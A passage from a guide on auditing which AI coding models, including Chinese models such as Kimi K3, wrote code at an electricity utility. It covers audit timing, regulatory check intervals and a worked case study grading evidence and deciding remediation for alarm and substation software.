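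The auditor works outward by following access to the code. At this utility, 34 people can change the 14 repositories directly, and nine more can change the shared libraries those repositories include. One of the libraries belongs to the team that runs the public website. That team's date-handling code runs in the control centre, though nobody had thought of it as writing control-centre software. The first detailed review therefore covers 43 people (31 staff and 12 contractors).

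### When to audit

An organisation should make its first inventory before it announces a ban or buys a new tool. After a ban, developers may delete the forbidden tools along with the settings and transcripts that would show what they had used them for. A company that buys a tool before taking the inventory may pay for something its developers already have, or choose one that can't replace the tool they depend on. If a tool is sending sensitive code to an unapproved service, however, the auditor should copy the tool's settings and block the service's address the same day, without waiting for the inventory.

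Government orders don't always leave time for an inventory. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told agencies to stop using software from the Russian company Kaspersky and gave them 30 days to identify it, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Orders Federal Government To Stop Using Kaspersky Software*. This year's DeepSeek order called for immediate removal, and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) counts 87 days between the order's date and its publication. A supplier that waited for publication to begin its inventory would already have been late in answering its customers.

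GitHub Copilot's changes last summer show how quickly an inventory can go out of date. If the utility had finished an annual audit on June 30, 2026, its inventory would have been out of date the next day, when GitHub added the first Chinese model to Copilot. The available evidence also changed five weeks later, when the Copilot app's automatic mode began to show which model had handled each completed request (GitHub, 2026).

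| Date | Change in Copilot | Effect on the June audit |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Kimi K2.7 Code arrives for individual subscribers | Developers' personal accounts can now reach a Chinese model |
| July 7 | Business customers get the model, switched off | Administrators have a new setting to check |
| July 29 | A setting for the default availability of new models appears but has no effect yet | Administrators have 28 days to choose |
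| August 6 | Kimi K3 arrives, on Fireworks AI | The list of hosts is incomplete |
| August 7 | GitHub announces that automatic mode in the Copilot app names the model | The auditor can see something that was hidden in June |
| August 26 | New models start to become available by default, except open-weight ones and a few others | The list of permitted models can grow without anyone's approval |

The July 29 change was easy to overlook. GitHub applied the label "inherits default" to models that nobody had configured, and from August 26 those models followed the new policy. GitHub did not change models that an administrator had deliberately enabled or disabled. A model that was off only because nobody had configured it could therefore be on in September.

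The next annual audit, in June 2027, would find neither of the two Kimi models in Copilot's menu, because GitHub withdrew K2.7 Code on October 2 and will withdraw K3 on December 14. GitHub added both models after the previous audit, so neither audit would list them, although each would describe the menu correctly. Even quarterly checks could have missed K2.7 Code, since July 5 was two days before business customers got it and October 5 was three days after GitHub withdrew it. The periodic review therefore has to use records collected throughout the period, as well as the settings on the day of the review.

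How often the utility should collect records depends on how soon they are deleted. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so the utility should run its inventory script every week and copy the model names and dates from the transcripts each time. It should download Copilot's usage report every month. It can then review rank A in full every three months and everything else once a year.

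Some events call for a check without waiting for the next review:

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| A tool adds, retires or moves a model | Model settings, fallbacks and the host |
| A supplier changes owner or renames its product | The contract, the base models and the program names the scan looks for |
| A government issues an order, or a customer adds a contract term | Every use of the named company's models, with dates |
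| Somebody reports that a tool copies code secretly | Installed versions and large uploads |
| A contractor leaves | Settings and transcripts, before anyone wipes the computer |

A legal change can affect a tool that hasn't changed. In September, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that the administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A rule on hosting could end Fireworks AI's Kimi service even if the utility kept all its settings the same.

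However, a new name in an inventory may belong to a model that was already there. UiPath's *July 2026* (2026), the release notes for an assistant that helps build office automations, lists Kimi K2.6 under the display name "Helix" in one version of the product and "Virtuoso" in others. The product uses the model's real name from the 2026.10 releases onward. An auditor who searched for "Kimi" in August would have missed the model, and one who compared the August list with a later one could report a Chinese model as new when it had been there since July.

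### Intervals in existing rules

No American rule sets how often a company must check which models write its code. The closest comparable rules cover finding computers and monitoring their configuration.

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* requires federal civilian agencies to search their networks for devices every seven days and to start checking those devices for vulnerabilities every 14 days. They must also be able to begin a search within 72 hours of a request from CISA and provide the available results within seven days of the request. The directive appears to be in force. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* listed it in September 2025 without the "Revoked" label that some older directives carry. In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive on security updates that revoked two earlier directives, but not 23-01, according to the news site Executive Gov.

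The directive doesn't bind a private utility, but its weekly interval suits developers' laptops, where anyone can install an extension in a minute. The 72-hour rule is also a good target for the events in the table above. If a customer asks whether the utility uses DeepSeek, the utility should be able to answer within three days if it keeps weekly records. But the directive excludes containers and third-party online services, so an agency could comply fully without examining its development containers or cloud agents.

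Electricity companies have their own binding standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. The current standard on configuration changes, CIP-010-4, requires utilities to check their most important control systems for changes at least every 35 days, according to MRO, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. In March FERC approved updated standards, including a successor to CIP-010-4. Troutman Energy Report (2026), a law firm's publication, reports that the new versions take effect in 2028, so CIP-010-4 applies until then.

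| Rule | Interval | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directive 23-01 | 7 days for devices, 14 for vulnerabilities | Federal civilian agencies' networked devices | Apparently in force |
| CIP-010-4 | 35 days | Changes to the recorded configuration of the most important control systems | In force |
| CIP-010-5 | 35 days for monitoring, 15 months for a vulnerability assessment | Changes that affect the security controls of those systems | Approved, from 2028 |

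Under the current standard, the configuration record includes custom software, so installing a new alarm program on a control-centre server counts as a change. Its successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, replaces that record with a narrower test of whether a change alters the behaviour of a security control. It also requires utilities to verify the source and integrity of software before installing it, if the source provides a way to do so. This check can show that a program came unaltered from the utility's own repository, but neither version requires the utility to record which model wrote the program.

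The 35-day interval would be too long for model records, because the auditor would lose five days of Claude Code transcripts in every cycle. NERC requires utilities to keep their evidence for three calendar years, which is also a reasonable period for records of who or what wrote control-centre code. MRO stresses that controls must be in place on the day a system comes into service, and the utility should likewise start logging a new coding tool on the day the tool is permitted rather than at the next review.

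### Five weeks at the utility

The utility begins its audit on November 2, 2026.

| Dates | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2–3 | Copy records that will soon expire, and keep new ones for longer | Transcripts back to October 3, gateway log back to June 1 |
| November 4–6 | Rank the repositories and list who can change the code | 14 of 310 repositories, 43 of 160 people |
| November 9–13 | Scan the computers and ask people which tools they use | Results from 171 of 180 systems |
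| November 16–20 | Match the 43 people's tools to models | 118 setups, of which 9 involve a Chinese model and 1 is unresolved |
| November 23–December 3 | Trace and review the affected rank A code | 102 commits in two repositories |
| December 4 | Decide what to allow | Four decisions |

Saving the records comes first because each day of delay can mean losing a day of transcripts. The nine systems without results are seven contractor-owned computers and the laptops of two employees on leave. Only one of the nine belongs to someone in the group of 43.

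A "setup" here means one tool with one set of model settings on one computer or account. For 76 of the 118 setups, the gateway log or the supplier's usage report lists only approved American models. Another 32 are installed, but the auditor found no record of anyone using them. The auditor doesn't call these unused, because an engineer could have used one of the tools at home in July. The report instead lists which records the auditor searched and for which dates.

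The auditor grades the remaining findings:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Two records made independently of each other agree, and nothing contradicts them |
| Probable | One reliable record supports the finding, and nothing contradicts it |
| Possible | The tool, access and dates allow it, but no record shows that it happened |
| Unresolved | Several answers remain open, and the auditor has no further record to obtain |

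Two records are independent only if neither could have been copied from the other. A Copilot usage report and the model name beside a Copilot answer both come from GitHub, so they count as one record. A gateway's log and the host's invoice count as two, because the utility made the log and the host made the invoice.

Each finding gets separate grades for the tool, the model and the code, because each can call for its own decision. If the utility is fairly sure that DeepSeek answered an engineer's requests, it should deal with the exposure of its data at once, whatever it decides about the repository.

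### Kimi K3 in the alarm software

The most serious finding concerns `alarm-ranking`, the program that determines which alarms control-room operators see first. Five of its developers use Claude Code through the utility's gateway. On September 14 an administrator set the gateway to fall back to Kimi K3 on Fireworks AI when Claude was overloaded. He chose it because it was cheap. Nobody told the developers, and Claude Code kept displaying the usual model name.

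The gateway log lists 2,860 requests from 37 people that went to Kimi between September 14 and November 17, when the auditor had the fallback switched off. Fireworks AI's invoices show almost the same number of tokens, so the auditor grades the model as confirmed. The auditor also grades the tool as confirmed, because Claude Code appears in both the laptop scan and the gateway log.

The code takes more work. The five developers made 64 commits to `alarm-ranking` between September 14 and November 24, a week after the fallback ended. The auditor compares the times of the answers in their transcripts with the gateway log:

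- 22 commits contain edits that came from Kimi.
- 13 contain only edits from Claude or none from an agent.
- 29 date from before October 3, and their transcripts no longer exist.

Kimi's work is therefore confirmed in 22 commits and possible in another 29. If the audit had started two weeks earlier, the transcripts would have gone back to September 19 and settled most of the 29.

The utility replaces Kimi with a second American model on all rank A work. Engineers who didn't write the changes review all 64 commits. The review includes the 13 that look clear, because a developer can paste code from one session into another. Some of the changes have been running in the control centre since October 19. Reinstalling the older version would also be a change to a control system and would need approval and testing, so the utility leaves the new version running and reviews those changes first.

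The reviewers find three flaws. In the worst, the program silently discards any alarm that arrives without a time. They also review 40 commits from before September 14 and find two flaws, so the rate is about 5 percent in both groups. The samples are too small to show that Kimi writes code as safely as Claude does, but they give the utility no reason to blame Kimi for the flaws.

At two hours per commit and $90 an hour, the second review costs $11,520. If the American fallback costs $40 more per month for each of the 43 people, avoiding it saves $1,720 a month, so the review uses up nearly seven months of savings.

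Whether to remove Kimi from the whole gateway is less clear. Booz Allen would remove it everywhere, and this case partly supports that position. A rule that confines a model to harmless code depends on every request taking the right route, and here 37 people shared a single route. The utility therefore takes Kimi off the gateway until it has a separate route for each rank. After that, it will allow Kimi for rank C. The utility already has a contract with the host and a log of every request, but it has never tested the model's code, so it will consider Kimi for rank B only after about 100 test runs on its own tasks.

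### The contractor's missing laptop

The unresolved case concerns `substation-link`, which carries commands from the control centre to substations. A contractor working on his own computer made 38 commits to it between June 22 and August 28. He says he used Cursor in automatic mode with a personal account that he has since closed, and that he replaced the computer in September. The repository contains a `.cursorrules` file that he added on his second day.

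The auditor grades the tool as probable rather than confirmed, because the statement and the file both come from the contractor. The auditor leaves the model unresolved. Composer 2.5 was Cursor's default at the time, but automatic mode could also have selected a model with no Chinese base, and a classifier couldn't reliably tell which one was used.

No record can establish which model was used, so the utility bases its decision on what the code does. Engineers review all 38 commits as though an unapproved model had written them, and they rewrite the 120 lines that format the commands from the specification. From now on, contractors may change rank A code only in the utility's own cloud workspaces. The audit report lists the model as unresolved and gives the dates and a list of the missing records. The utility has no federal contracts, so no government rule requires it to report the case,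 but its lawyers check whether it has promised any customer not to use Chinese models.

The other four setups that involve a Chinese model are less urgent, because the auditor finds no sign of them in rank A code. The decisions are as follows:

| Finding | Tool | Model | Code | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 behind the gateway (5 setups) | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed in 22 commits, possible in 29 | Replace the model for rank A, and review all 64 commits again |
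| Contractor's Cursor account (1 setup) | Probable | Unresolved | Possible in 38 commits | Restrict contractors to the utility's workspaces, and review all 38 commits again |
| Composer 2.5, used for internal reports (3 setups) | Confirmed | Probable | Possible, in rank C only | Allow for rank C, and block Cursor from rank A and B repositories |
| Qwen3-Coder on a test laptop (1 setup) | Confirmed | Confirmed by its hash | No sign | Allow for offline tests, without access to the repositories |

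The grade for Composer 2.5 is based on Cursor's usage export and its announcement of the base model. Both come from one company, so the grade is only probable. That is good enough for internal reports, but the utility would want independent evidence for relay code.

By December 4, four of the six suppliers have answered the questions about their models. The utility gives the other two until the end of the month and has its engineers test those suppliers' next deliveries in full before installing them. In January the auditor moves on to the 66 repositories in rank B, starting with those changed by the other 32 people whose requests went to Kimi.
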